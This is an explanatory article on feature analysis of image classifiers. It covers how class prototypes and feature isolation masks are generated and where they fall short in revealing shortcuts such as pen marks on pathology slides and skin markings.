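# Reading feature analyses of image classifiers: what class prototypes and feature isolations can and cannot show about safety

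## What feature analyses of image classifiers claim to show

An image classifier is a program, today nearly always a neural network, that sorts images into a fixed list of classes, such as dog breeds, road signs, or benign and malignant moles. Nobody writes the sorting rules. Training adjusts a very large number of internal weights until the network's answers match the labels on a collection of example images, so the network may work very well without anyone knowing what it responds to. Feature analysis is an attempt to find this out. A tool produces pictures of what drives the classifier towards a given class, and a person judges from them whether the classifier has learned the right thing.

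The word "feature" has two meanings in this field, and much confusion comes from switching between them without saying so. A feature can be a property of an image, such as fur or a blue pen line, or it can be a direction in the network's internal activity, which may not correspond to anything people have a word for.

### From pixels to class scores

An image enters the network as a list of numbers. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size, gives 150,528 of them. The network then rewrites this list layer by layer. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, write the process in a notation that they use for language models but that fits any layered network:

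a(0) = x, and a(l) = f(l)(a(l−1)) for l = 1, …, L

Here x is the image, f(l) is the operation that layer l performs, and a(l) is the list of numbers the layer outputs. The lists between the first and last are the internal activity.

The last layer of a classifier produces one number per class, called the class score or logit, which can be any size, positive or negative. To turn the scores into probabilities, the program raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of all the results, so that the probabilities add up to one. A slide classifier with a score of 2 for "malignant" and 3 for "benign" therefore gives a 27% probability of malignancy.

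The probabilities depend only on the differences between scores. If a pen mark on the slide lowers the benign score from 3 to 0 and leaves the malignant score at 2, the probability of malignancy rises from 27% to 88%. An analysis of the malignant score alone would miss the pen mark's effect.

### Shortcuts that test accuracy hides

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but not reliably in use. Medical images contain many, and on pathology slides the obvious candidate is ink. Some pathologists outline the region of interest on the glass with a pen, and the outline shows up in the scan. *Ink Marker Segmentation in Histopathology Images Using Deep Learning* (Maleki, Afshari and colleagues, 2020) reports that about 12% of slides in The Cancer Genome Atlas, one of the largest public collections, have ink on them. Unlike dust and air bubbles, which land anywhere,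 pen marks are mostly close to tissue that matters for the diagnosis (*Tissue Cross-Section and Pen Marking Segmentation in Whole Slide Images*, 2024), so a network can learn to predict the label from them.

Surgical ink on skin has misled a melanoma detector already on the market. In *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance*, Winkler, Fink and colleagues (2019) tested a detector approved in Europe as a medical device. They photographed the same 130 lesions, 107 benign and 23 malignant, with and without a violet surgical marking. The ink raised the number of false alarms from 17 to 58, which cut specificity, the share of benign lesions that the detector called benign, from 84.1% to 45.8%. Sensitivity, the share of melanomas caught, rose slightly, from 95.7% to 100%, because the ink made the detector more likely to call any lesion melanoma.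 The team suspected, but did not establish, that this happened because markings were common in the melanoma images used for training.

Ordinary testing fails to catch this because developers usually test on images set aside from the same collection, so any quirk in the training images is also in the test images. *Uncovering and Correcting Shortcut Learning in Machine Learning Models* (Nauta, Walsh and colleagues, 2021) demonstrates this with a public archive of skin images, where coloured calibration patches appeared in 46% of the benign images and none of the malignant ones. The team split the images at random into a training and a test set and trained VGG16, a standard network. Its specificity on the full test set was 0.750, an average of 0.999 on benign images with a patch and 0.537, close to chance, on benign images without one.

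The shortcut explains only part of that gap. When the team painted over the patches with artificial skin, specificity on those images was still 0.788, so the images were probably easier to classify anyway. But the headline figure gave no reason to check for a shortcut.

Newer models have the problem as well. *RoentMod* (2025) used an image generator to add signs of a single disease to chest X-rays, then ran existing diagnostic models on the edited images. It reports that the edits also shifted the predicted probabilities of other diseases in every model tested, including two foundation models (large models trained for many tasks at once), and concludes that all of the models likely use shortcuts. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) reviews studies in which traces of a patient's sex, age or race, in forms that people cannot readily see, act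 as unintended predictors of a diagnosis. A picture is of limited help in finding such shortcuts if the viewer would not recognise them.

### The three outputs of a per-class analysis

The makers of feature-analysis tools hope to find such faults before a hospital does. One of these tools is the Interpretability Engine, made by the startup Leap Labs. Its page in a software package index, piwheels' *leap-ie* (2023), lists releases from September 2023 to June 2024. Its documentation, Leap Labs' *Leap Interpretability Engine*, describes three outputs, and most per-class analyses include some version of them.

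The class prototype is an image that the tool synthesises from scratch, adjusting pixels step by step to maximise the model's output for one class. (It differs from the stored prototypes in some networks, which are learned reference patterns that the network compares with an image to classify it.) Leap Labs calls the class prototype a representation of what the model "thinks" the class is. The documentation says that the prototype maximises the probability of the class, but it also asks users to supply a model that returns logits and "NOT probabilities". The company's research paper, *Prototype Generation* (Tagade and Rumbelow, 2023), specifies that the target is the class score. There would therefore be no reason to expect the malignant prototype to include the pen mark that worked only by lowering the benign score.

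Entanglement is a list of the other classes that share features with the prototype. A prototype for "cat" will usually be entangled with "dog", because both have fur. Leap Labs claims that unexpected entanglement is a very good indicator of where the classifier will make mistakes in use.

Feature isolation is a mask over an image that marks the parts said to support one class. The tool can apply the mask to a prototype, to show what two entangled classes have in common, or to an ordinary photograph. According to the documentation, isolation "isolates which features in the input the model is using". This is a causal claim, but the documentation includes no experiment to support it.

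Leap Labs uses a hypothetical example to explain why anyone would want a prototype. If a classifier were trained to diagnose cancer from biopsy slides, the prototype for "malignant" would let its owner check that it relies on the shape of the cells rather than on "lab markings on the slides". The worry is sensible, given the ink figures above, but the documentation describes no slide classifier in which a prototype revealed such a marking.

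Tagade and Rumbelow argue that because the method needs no test images, it can find failures that appear in none of them. They concede that a prototype cannot guarantee how a model will behave, but reply that a test set cannot either, since two models may agree on every test image and differ on the next one. This reply is fair but limited. They conclude that prototypes usefully complement measured accuracy but are no "magic bullet", a more modest claim than the documentation makes.

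The choice of settings also affects what a prototype looks like. In its founding statement, Leap Labs warned against methods tweaked "to get a result that looks sensible to humans". The documentation nevertheless advises users to turn a smoothing penalty up if a prototype looks noisy and down if it looks blurry, and compares this to focusing a microscope. But microscope users know roughly what a sharp image should look like, while users generating a prototype may not. Smoothing until the picture looks clean might remove fine detail such as a thin pen line.

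### One prediction or the whole model

A mask over a photograph explains one prediction, as does an attribution map, which scores each pixel or region by its contribution to an output. Researchers call these explanations local. A prototype is a global explanation because it represents a class and is not derived from any particular photograph.

Feature isolations and class prototypes each lack information that the other provides. If the mask on one biopsy slide covers the pen line, the classifier may rely on ink everywhere, or it may have found little else to use on that slide. Only more slides can settle which. If the malignant prototype contains blue streaks, it shows that blue streaks can help raise the malignant score in a synthetic image, but not how often they decide the prediction on real slides. Nauta and colleagues instead got a global answer by making the same edit to every relevant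 image in the test set and counting how many predictions changed. This method requires knowing beforehand which feature to suspect.

In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026), AI agents rather than people audit the internal features of a model that reads chest X-rays. For each feature, an agent sees the five training images on which the feature is most active, with the active region overlaid, and decides whether it is spurious. The edge of a collapsed lung counts as genuine evidence, and ribs are neutral. The agents are told to judge only what the overlay marks, so they assess where a feature is active and whether a radiologist would care about that place, but not whether the feature changes the diagnosis.

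### Four claims, and what each would take

Suppose someone analyses the slide classifier and finds bluish streaks in the malignant prototype, and an isolation mask that covers a pen line on one malignant slide. The natural summary, "The model uses the ink", could mean any of the following.

1. A stated change to the ink changes the malignant score.
2. The ink is needed for the prediction, or is enough for it.
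3. The picture shows the computation inside the network.
4. The picture predicts what the classifier will do with new slides.

Claims further down the list generally need more evidence, though the order is not strict. For example, someone might predict a classifier's behaviour quite well without knowing how it works inside.

Supporting the first claim requires changing the ink and comparing the scores. Joshi and colleagues distinguish this kind of evidence from association alone. Slides with ink might tend to get high malignant scores simply because more of them contain cancer. The claim must also state how the ink was removed, because different methods are not equivalent. When Winkler and colleagues cropped their marked photographs to the lesion alone, specificity rose to 97.2%, compared with 84.1% for the same lesions without any ink. Cropping had therefore removed something besides the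 ink that was causing false alarms. To check for side effects like this, Nauta and colleagues painted over random spots in images that had no patch. Sensitivity fell only from 0.902 to 0.870, so the painting itself had little effect.

*Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* (Kelly and Chockler, 2025) defines when a set of pixels is sufficient for a classification and when it is necessary. A set is sufficient if the classifier still gives the original class with everything else masked. It is necessary if masking only that set changes the class. In both cases the set must be minimal, meaning that no smaller part of it meets the same condition. On the biopsy slide, one would mask everything except the pen line to test whether it is sufficient, and mask only the pen line to test whether it is necessary.

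Pixels that are sufficient for a class on their own may not be sufficient once other pixels are added. Kelly and Chockler found a small set of pixels in a photograph of a ladybug that was sufficient for the class "ladybug". When they added a few more pixels from the same photograph, the classifier's answer changed to "eft", a young newt, although it labels the complete photograph a ladybug. Similarly, a pen line that produces a prediction on a blank background may not produce it on a real slide.

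In the skin images, the patch was enough to change a classification far more often than it was needed for one. Removing the patches from benign images changed the classification of 21.1% of them, so the patch was not needed in about four cases out of five. Inserting patches into malignant images changed the classification of 69.5% of them from malignant to benign, and sensitivity fell from 0.886 to 0.191. The removal test alone would have made the shortcut look fairly mild. Because the insertions leave the rest of the image in place, "enough" here means enough to outweigh a visible cancer, which is a harder test than Kelly and Chockler's.

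Even if the ink passes both tests, it remains unclear what inside the network responds to it. The network might have an internal direction that responds to the colour blue, or one that responds to long smooth curves, or it might react to dense tissue only where a line runs beside it. Any of these could put pen-like streaks into a prototype. To tell them apart, an experimenter has to alter the internal activity directly and see how the score changes. Joshi and colleagues add that a successful experiment of this sort supports a claim about the tested conditions but does not show that one has found *the* mechanism, since other parts of the network may produce the same effect.

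A hospital cares about predicting how a classifier will behave on its own slides, which may have green ink, arrows in place of outlines, or no ink at all. Leap Labs claims that prototypes help users predict behaviour on unseen data, but plausible predictions can be wrong. For example, inserting patches into malignant images changed 33.5% of the predictions of a classifier that Nauta and colleagues had retrained on images with every patch painted out. One would expect such a classifier to ignore patches, and the team had not expected the result and could not fully explain it.

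A predictive claim needs to be supported by forecasts made in advance and compared with what happened. *A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models* (2026) illustrates this, though with a numerical score rather than a picture. The study computed a score from the internal activity of each of 20 pathology models, before any training for a particular task, and then measured how much a planted shortcut damaged the classifiers built on them. Models with better scores suffered less damage on all three benchmarks. The relationship was weaker on images from sources held out of training, with correlations of 0.64, 0.85 and 0.77, because the drop in performance on those images also reflects how well a model performs on images from an unfamiliar hospital.

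## How a class prototype is generated

A program generates a class prototype by adjusting an image while the classifier's weights stay fixed, which is the reverse of training. Researchers call this activation maximisation. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) traces the idea to 2009 and gives the procedure that later methods usually use as their baseline.

### Climbing the class score

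The aim is to find

x̂ = argmax h_c(x)

where h_c(x) is the score of image x for class c, and argmax means the x that makes this score highest. Nobody can solve this directly for a deep network, so the program climbs towards a solution:

1. Start with an image, usually random noise.
2. Run it through the classifier and compute the gradient of the class score. This is one number per pixel value, and it says how fast the score would rise if that value rose.
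3. Add a small multiple of the gradient to the image: x ← x + η∇h_c(x). The multiplier η is the learning rate.
4. Repeat for a fixed number of steps.

Nothing indicates when the ascent has reached a peak. Olah and colleagues found that their images kept improving as they increased the number of steps exponentially, which means the ascent had slowed but not finished. The number of steps is therefore a choice, and published recipes range at least from 256 to 2,560. There may also be many separate peaks, in which case the starting image affects which one the program reaches.

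The analyst also chooses whether to maximise the class score or the class probability. Olah and colleagues got better-looking images from the class score. The usual explanation is that a program can raise a class's probability just by lowering the scores of other classes, though they suggest that the probability may also be harder to optimise. The probability is still the better target for revealing a pen mark that works only by lowering the benign score, even if the image looks worse.

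### Why the unconstrained image is noise

Without further constraints, the result is a set of fine patterns that look meaningless but produce a strong response in the classifier. This can happen because tiny changes to many pixel values add up. Suppose the values run from 0 to 1, and each of the image's 150,528 values affects the class score at an average rate of 0.05 per unit. Changing every value by 0.01, which is too little to see, in the direction that raises the score would then raise it by about 75. Drawing a recognisable animal would be a very inefficient way to raise the score by the same amount.

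The network's design also contributes. Olah and colleagues point to layers that skip or pool neighbouring pixels, which leave checkerboard patterns in the gradient, but they say they do not fully understand the effect. According to *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One* (2026), unconstrained ascent can exploit quirks of a particular model, and the resulting images transfer poorly to other models.

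The noise is a correct solution to the formula, and the classifier does respond to it, but we can learn little from it about how the classifier responds to photographs. Each constraint below changes the problem to try to produce an image that a person can interpret.

### What each constraint does to the picture

**High-frequency penalty.** The program maximises h_c(x) − λR(x), where R(x) measures how much neighbouring pixels differ and λ sets the weight of the penalty. This suppresses noise, but Olah and colleagues note that it also discourages real edges. The effect is strongest for thin marks such as pen lines. A dark line 100 pixels long and one pixel wide has about 200 pixel borders with its background, while a 10-by-10 square of the same area has 40, so the penalty for the line is about five times as large.

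Before each step, the program randomly shifts, rotates or rescales the image, so a pattern survives only if it raises the score on average over many altered copies. This mostly removes pixel-level noise, along with features that raise the score in only one place or at one angle, such as a hospital's label in the corner of an X-ray. Leap Labs suggests turning the transformations off for images like brain scans, where location matters, and marks the option "VERY experimental".

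**Fourier parameterisation.** Every image is a sum of waves, with broad waves for large shapes and fine ones for detail. Olah and colleagues adjust the waves instead of the pixels, after rescaling them so that all frequencies have equal energy and removing the usual correlations between colours. This leaves the peaks in place but changes the direction of steepest ascent, so it may change which peak the program reaches. They could not tell whether the method only speeds up the search or also acts as a constraint. With the other constraints switched off, it seemed to reduce the fine patterns.

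A classifier may rate some classes as more likely than others even when the image is random noise. Tagade and Rumbelow therefore adjust the noise until the classifier gives every class roughly the same probability, then start to maximise its output for the chosen class.

The Leap Labs tool adds a transparency channel, which gives each pixel an opacity value, so that areas with no effect on the prediction can stay transparent. Viewers then don't have to interpret leftover background. A related option optimises only the opacity and produces shapes and textures without colour. It could show the outline of a pen mark but not that the ink is violet.

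**Diversity term.** One image shows one way to get a high score. To get several, Olah and colleagues generate a batch and reward differences within it. For each image they compute a table G, whose entry for channels i and j is the product of the two channels' responses, summed over all positions:

G(i,j) = Σ layer[x,y,i] · layer[x,y,j]

A channel is a set of internal units that respond to the same pattern, each at a different place in the image. The diversity term is the negative sum of the cosine similarities between the tables for each pair of images. Cosine similarity measures how closely two lists of numbers match in their proportions, regardless of how large the numbers are.

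Adding a term that rewards differences among the generated images can change how a unit is interpreted. One internal unit's ordinary visualisation suggested that it responded to the tops of dogs' heads, with both eyes showing. The diverse set included images without eyes, which made fur texture the better guess. Photographs that activated the unit, including one of a spoon with a fur-like colour and texture, broadly confirmed this. But the term can also add unrelated objects, such as stray eyes. Rerunning the program without the term is not enough to replace it. Cadena, Weis and colleagues (2018) found in *Diverse feature visualizations* that varying the starting image or sampling at random underestimates the range of things that even fairly low-level units respond to.

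### Two recipes compared

The settings below are those Olah and colleagues used for most of their images and those Tagade and Rumbelow used for class prototypes. Many of the images from Olah and colleagues show internal channels rather than classes.

| Setting | Olah and colleagues | Tagade and Rumbelow |
|---|---|---|
| What the program adjusts | Waves, with colours decorrelated | Pixel values |
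| Starting image | Random noise | Random noise, then balanced |
| High-frequency penalty | None | Yes |
| Random shift | Up to 16 pixels, then up to 8 | Up to half the image |
| Random scaling | 0.95 to 1.05 | 0.7 to 1.3 |
| Random rotation | Up to 5 degrees | Up to 180 degrees |
| Optimiser and learning rate | Adam, 0.05 | Adam, 0.05 |
| Steps | 2,560 | 512 |

Adam is a standard version of gradient ascent that adapts the step size for each number it adjusts. The two learning rates are not really comparable because they apply to different quantities, even though they look the same.

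Running the Leap Labs tool with its default settings does not reproduce the published recipe either. The documented defaults are a learning rate of 0.005 and 1,000 steps, with the transparency channel on and the balanced start off. The statement "We used prototype generation" therefore does not adequately describe a method.

### How the settings were chosen

Tagade and Rumbelow chose their transformations by testing 125 combinations, made from five options each for scaling, rotation and shifting, on the goldfish class of ResNet-18, a small standard network. They kept the combination whose prototype had the highest path similarity, meaning that its internal activations were most like the average for 100 real goldfish photographs.

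This is better than choosing by eye, but the criterion hardly separated the leading candidates. The top candidate allowed rotations of up to 180 degrees and scored 0.564. The second allowed only up to 30 degrees and scored 0.563, and the fifth scored 0.560. Allowing a fish to appear upside down perhaps matters little, but for a road sign with an arrow, the same choice could determine whether the arrow appears in the prototype.

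The search also used real photographs, which qualifies the claim that the method is independent of data. A criterion based on the average photograph probably favours features that most photographs share. If 12% of slides have ink on them, as in the public collection described earlier, the ink will have little influence on the average, and settings that bring it out will do only slightly better on this criterion.

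### Why weak features disappear

Even with perfect settings, maximising a score favours whatever raises it most. Suppose that the malignant score depends on just two features of a slide, the amount of abnormal cell shape, a, and the amount of ink, b:

score = 3a + 0.3b, with a² + b² = 1

The condition stands for the limited contrast and space in an image. The best mix has the same proportions as the weights, so a = 3/√(3² + 0.3²) ≈ 0.995 and b ≈ 0.10. The ink is about ten times fainter than the cells, and leaving it out would lower the score only from 3.015 to 3. If the features instead had to share a fixed area, so that a + b = 1 with neither below zero, the best image would contain no ink.

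The ink could still change the diagnosis on real slides. If a slide has a malignant score of 2.0 and a benign score of 2.2, a full-strength pen line (b = 1) raises the malignant score by 0.3 to 2.3, which changes the diagnosis to malignant. The prototype correctly shows what raises the score most, but the user wanted to know what might change the diagnosis in a close case.

Tagade and Rumbelow ran into this problem themselves. In their contribution to *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024), where the task was to reveal planted faults, they report that maximising the class score tended to hide subtler features behind the stronger natural ones. They switched to an objective based on cosine similarity. *Probing the Probes* (2025) gives a typical objective of this kind:

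f(x) · v / ‖f(x)‖

where f(x) is the internal activity at some layer, v is the direction of interest, and ‖f(x)‖ is the overall size of the activity. Doubling the activity no longer helps, so the program cannot gain by piling on more of the strongest feature. (It still needs random transformations, because on its own this objective often produces fine-grained artefacts too.)

In the two-feature example, however, the switch would not bring back the ink. The cosine similarity between (a, b) and the weights (3, 0.3) is highest at the same mix as before, and dropping the ink lowers it only from 1 to 0.995. Similarly, Tagade and Rumbelow found in practice that the tendency was still visible after the change. They concluded that reliable detection would probably need larger batches and careful tuning of the diversity weight, which might make the method hard to use at scale.

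### Fixing the magnitudes: MACO

Olah's recipe works less well on newer, deeper networks. In *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) applied it to a vision transformer, which processes an image as a grid of patches. They found that the resulting images had far more energy in the fine ripples than photographs have, and adding more transformations did not fix this.

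Their method, MACO, goes back to the waves. Each wave has a magnitude, which is its strength, and a phase, which determines where its light and dark bands fall. MACO fixes every magnitude at its average over a large set of photographs and lets the program adjust only the phases:

x̂ = F⁻¹(r·e^(iφ)), with r fixed and φ chosen to maximise the score

Here r is the list of magnitudes, φ the list of phases, and F⁻¹ the operation that turns waves back into an image. The method is based on the idea that people recognise objects mainly by phase. It runs for 256 steps, with no penalty weight and only two transformations, random noise and random crops that cover a quarter of the image on average. A transparency map, made by averaging the gradients from the whole run, then fades out areas that had little influence.

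Fel and colleagues also measured how much the constraints lower the class score. On one vision transformer, the complete method reached a score of 5.12. Removing the transparency map, then the crops, then the noise raised the score to 11.7 but moved the images steadily further from real photographs of the class. They add that a visualisation may have to depart from the natural spectrum to reveal a spurious feature, so the image a safety analyst needs could do badly on their own realism scores.

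MACO remains in use. *Zero-Shot Faithful Textual Explanations via Directional-Derivative Influence on Predictions* (2026) uses it to illustrate directions in a classifier's internal activity, choosing the size of the shift along each direction to make the change easy to see. This is reasonable for an illustration, but it means the pictures don't show how large the effect is on ordinary images.

### Methods of 2025 and 2026

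The classic recipe is still in use. *SALVE* (2025) starts from random noise, penalises large pixel values and differences between neighbouring pixels, and applies random transformations, much as researchers did in 2017. *Direct Ascent Synthesis* (2025) builds the image as a sum of layers at increasing resolutions, from a single pixel stretched over the whole frame up to full resolution. This steers the ascent towards natural-looking images without an image generator. The larger change is that several new methods rely on real photographs, or on a model trained on them, to determine what an image should look like.

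*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) uses real images as a reference instead of maximising the score. The method runs 50 real images of the class through the classifier and records how strongly each channel responds across the image. It then adjusts a new image until its responses have a similar distribution. To compare two distributions, it sorts both lists of responses and takes the squared differences between matching ranks. Repeating a pattern no longer helps, because a hundred copies of a dog's eye would produce far more strong responses than a real photograph does.

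VITAL's images are much clearer. ResNet-50, a standard network, assigned 99.9% of them to the intended class, compared with 29.4% for MACO and 21.3% for the Fourier recipe. CLIP, a separate model that matches images with text, recognised 66.6% of VITAL's images, close to its 69.1% on real ones, but only 12.9% of MACO's. An image made to maximise one class's score can still end up in another class because raising that score does not stop others from rising further.

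The MACO figure is specific to one test setup and should not be generalized to the method as a whole. Fel and colleagues reported that another classifier, MobileNet, correctly labeled 93% of MACO images made from a related network at a higher resolution. But when Görgün and colleagues raised MACO's resolution from 224 to 1,024 pixels, the share of its images that ResNet-50 classified as intended fell from 29.4% to 2.1%.

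VITAL's picture depends on the reference images as well as on the classifier, which is a more basic drawback for finding shortcuts. When Görgün and colleagues added 20 images from other classes to the reference set, CLIP's recognition rate fell from 66.6% to 47.3%, although the classifier had not changed. If some reference slides have ink on them, ink may appear in the picture of the malignant class because the network detects it, whether or not it affects the diagnosis. Weighting the responses by their estimated relevance to the class reduces this problem, but Görgün and colleagues report that the weighted pictures show less of the object and are harder to understand. VITAL also performs poorly on complex scenes such as ambulances, and in one vision transformer it failed to represent scorpions and water snakes clearly.

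DEXTER, by Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues (2025), generates the images with Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model. It searches for words that make Stable Diffusion produce images that the classifier assigns to the class with high probability. The images are realistic, but not all of them activate the class. For some classes all 100 generated images did, and for others only 20 did. DEXTER keeps the ones that do. The average was 87.9 out of 100 for 15 classes tested on genuine features and 63.0 for 15 classes tested on spurious ones, where an analyst would most want the method to do well. Stable Diffusion scored 86.4 on the genuine features when given only the name of the class. A realistic picture of a dog activates "dog" without any search, and it gives little information about what this particular classifier learned.

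Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, explain why a maximum may be a poor example in the first place. Imagine grey television static in which every pixel varies independently around mid-grey. The single most probable image is plain grey, yet no real frame of static looks like that. Maximising a score minus a penalty picks out this kind of peak, and the peak also reflects the preferences built into the penalty. Zhou and colleagues instead draw samples from

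q(x) ∝ p(x)·exp(β·s(x))

where p(x) is how probable the image is according to a model of natural images, s(x) is the activation of interest, and β sets how strongly to favour it. Each sample is a plausible image with an unusually high activation, and a set of samples shows some of the variety.

Four human raters found these images clearer than MACO's, with an average of 2.92 against 1.92 on a scale from 1 to 4. But the experiments tested internal features rather than class scores. These features were found by a variant of a sparse autoencoder (a second network that represents the classifier's internal activity as a few active features). Zhou and colleagues also accept that favoring natural images may miss evidence that the model uses but that looks unnatural. A cruder method with weaker assumptions is therefore still worth running alongside the newer ones to help rule out shortcuts.

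### What an analyst should record

*Class Visualizations and Activation Atlases for Enhancing Interpretability* (2026) applies class visualisation to pathology slides. It warns that the images depend on the network, the data and the optimisation settings, and are not faithful reconstructions of how the model decides. The researchers trained five versions of their classifier to estimate accuracy but, to save computing time, made images from only one. Readers need such details to judge whether a blue streak in an image, or the lack of one, means anything.

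The record should therefore start with the exact model file and the preprocessing, followed by:

- the target (class score, probability or cosine similarity) and the starting image;
- every penalty weight, transformation range, learning rate and step count, including software defaults;
- how the analyst chose these settings, on which class, and whether before or after seeing the prototypes;
- any reference photographs or image generator;
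- the random seeds, the number of runs per class, and the score that each final image reached.

A few runs can easily miss a feature that doesn't appear every time. If a pen line appears in one run out of five, three independent runs will miss it about half the time (0.8³ ≈ 0.51), and it takes 14 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it. Görgün and colleagues used three seeds per class. The runs must also differ from one another. In the Leap Labs tool, listing a class three times produces three prototypes, but by default they all start from the same blank image and the diversity weight is zero. More runs will not help if the objective suppresses the feature every time, as in the two-feature example.

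Discarded images belong in the record too, with the reason for each. DEXTER drops images that fail to activate the class or that Stable Diffusion's safety filter rejects, and both rules are at least explicit. An analyst who reruns a noisy prototype until it looks like a tumour is also filtering images, and may discard the only one containing ink, a possible sign that the classifier relies on ink marks.

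## How the features for one class are isolated in an image

A feature isolation starts from an existing image, such as a biopsy slide, whereas a prototype usually starts from noise. A program hides parts of the image, runs what is left through the classifier, and searches for a mask that separates the parts supporting one class from the rest.

### Searching for a mask

A mask m gives every pixel a value between 0 (hide) and 1 (keep). A network usually needs a complete image, so the program has to put something in the hidden places. Researchers call this filling the baseline. With x for the original image and b for the baseline, the altered image is

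x′ = m·x + (1 − m)·b

Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, considered three baselines: a constant colour, random noise and a blurred copy of the image. They also described two searches. The deletion search looks for the smallest region whose removal makes the class output collapse:

minimise λ·Σ(1 − m) + f_c(x′)

The preservation search looks for the smallest region that keeps the output high on its own:

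minimise λ·Σm − f_c(x′)

Here f_c(x′) is the classifier's output for class c, the sum runs over all pixels, and λ sets the penalty for each pixel hidden (in deletion) or kept (in preservation). The program follows the gradient, as it does for a prototype, but adjusts the mask instead of the pixels.

The search can still exploit quirks of the network, because a mask with fine structure can draw. In one photograph the mask added swirls along the rim of a cup. In another it put sharp marks in the sky and left alone the pole that it should have deleted. Fong and Vedaldi therefore used a coarse mask of 28 by 28 cells, which the program enlarges and shifts slightly at random, and added a penalty for differences between neighbouring mask values:

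minimise λ₁·Σ(1 − m) + λ₂·Σ|∇m|^β + average of f_c(x′) over the shifts

∇m is the change in the mask from one pixel to the next, and β was usually 3. On an image 224 pixels wide, each cell covers 8 by 8 pixels, so the mask can't isolate a one-pixel pen line from the tissue beside it. The masks also did badly on very small objects, which Fong and Vedaldi blamed on the penalties.

*Explaining by Removing*, a 2020 review of methods that hide parts of the input, calls these optimisation tricks key to visually compelling explanations. A neat outline therefore depends partly on the optimisation settings.

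The method found one apparent shortcut. For a photograph labelled "chocolate sauce", the mask covered a spoon and not the jar of sauce, which suggested that the classifier relied on the spoon. Blurring each object by hand confirmed that the spoon mattered more to the prediction. Spoons also seemed to outnumber jars in that class of ImageNet, the collection of labelled photographs used for training.

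### Fixing the area of the mask

The weights λ₁ and λ₂ are a problem because the class output, the size of the mask and its smoothness have no common unit. Different weights give different masks, and Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi (2019), in *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*, point out that there is no clear way to compare them. They fix the area instead:

m_a = argmax f_c(x′), over smooth masks that keep a fraction a of the image

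The program holds the mask to this area by sorting the mask values and penalising any difference from a list with the right number of zeros and ones. It repeats the search for several areas, from 5% to 80% of the image, and reports the smallest one at which the score reaches a chosen threshold, by default the score of the unaltered photograph. The result is easier to interpret because it means the search found no smaller smooth mask, among the areas tried, that reaches the threshold.

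In one photograph of a porcupine, about 15% of the image scored higher than the whole image. The rest must have been lowering the score, at least compared with a blurred version. This happens often enough to matter when reading masks, because a preservation mask leaves out both the parts that have no effect on the class's score and the parts that lower it.

Leap Labs' documentation lists a learning rate for the mask (0.05 by default), a penalty of 1 on fine patterns in the mask, and a maximum of 1,000 steps, but it does not give the formula or name the baseline. It also does not specify whether the tool searches by deletion or preservation, so someone looking at one of its isolations cannot tell whether the marked region is supposed to be enough for the class or needed for it.

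### Enough and needed can come apart

Suppose that a classifier computes its score for "horse" as

score = max(animal, watermark)

where each term is 4 if the thing is visible and 0 if it is hidden. A photograph contains both, so its score is 4.

| Region in the mask | Score if only this region is visible | Score if only this region is hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Animal | 4 | 4 |
| Watermark | 4 | 4 |
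| Both | 4 | 0 |

If the animal's head and the watermark are each enough to produce the class score, deleting just one of them won't change it. An analyst who deletes only the watermark may therefore conclude that the classifier ignores it. A preservation search can also miss the watermark. If the head covers 5% of the image and the watermark 7%, the smallest sufficient mask shows only the head, as the owner hoped, even though the classifier would give the same score to an empty field with the watermark on it.

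The deletion search can reveal the watermark because it has to hide both the animal and the watermark to lower the score. Fong and colleagues also describe a hybrid search that can reveal it. The hybrid maximises the score of the kept part minus the score of the rest of the image. This difference is 4 − 4 = 0 for the animal alone and 4 − 0 = 4 for both regions together.

Kelly and Chockler similarly define a complete explanation as a minimal set of pixels that is both sufficient and necessary. In the horse photograph, this set is the animal plus the watermark. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations*, from September 2026, adopts the same definition.

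Another remedy is to look for more than one sufficient region. *Generating Part-Based Global Explanations Via Correspondence* (2025) collects as many minimal sufficient sets of regions as it can find in each image. It counts a set as sufficient if the classifier still produces more than 90% of its original output for the class when everything else is blurred. *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong* (2025) points out that with a low enough threshold, any combination of patches would count.

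### Why the other classes matter

A mask for one class also depends on whether the program works with the class score or the probability. Suppose that class A has a score of 4 and class B has a score of 3, with no other classes. The probability of A is

e⁴ / (e⁴ + e³) ≈ 0.73

If hiding a region lowers class B's score to 1 and leaves class A's at 4, the probability of A rises to 0.95. The region contained evidence for B and nothing that affects A's score, but hiding it still improves the result of a search that maximizes A's probability.

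The reverse case, in which a region lowers B's score, is more dangerous. If hiding the region raises B's score from 3 to 6, the probability of A falls from 0.73 to 0.12. A deletion mask based on probability would mark the region as support for A, while one based on A's score would leave it out. The pen mark in the first section is an example, since it made a slide look malignant by lowering the benign score.

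Fong and Vedaldi minimised the class probability, while Fong and colleagues used the class score. Both choices are valid, but they measure different things. For a two-class slide classifier, the difference between the malignant and benign scores is probably the most useful target, because it alone determines the diagnosis. By default, Leap Labs' tool isolates features for the three most probable classes. Its documentation does not specify which of these quantities the mask search uses.

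### Enough for the classifier, meaningless to people

The smoothness penalty assumes that the evidence for a class lies in compact regions. *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies* (Carter, Jain and colleagues, 2020) drops this assumption. Its method starts with a complete image and repeatedly masks the pixel whose removal lowers the classifier's confidence least, replacing it with the average pixel value. The pixels that remain longest form the isolated subset.

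The first experiments used CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small photographs in ten classes, each 32 by 32 pixels. Keeping 5% of an image leaves about 51 scattered pixels. A ResNet18 network classified 95.2% of the full test images correctly and 94.8% of the images reduced to these pixels. When the 5% was chosen at random, the network did no better than chance. Two other networks gave similar results, and all three assigned slightly higher confidence on average to the reduced images than to the full ones.

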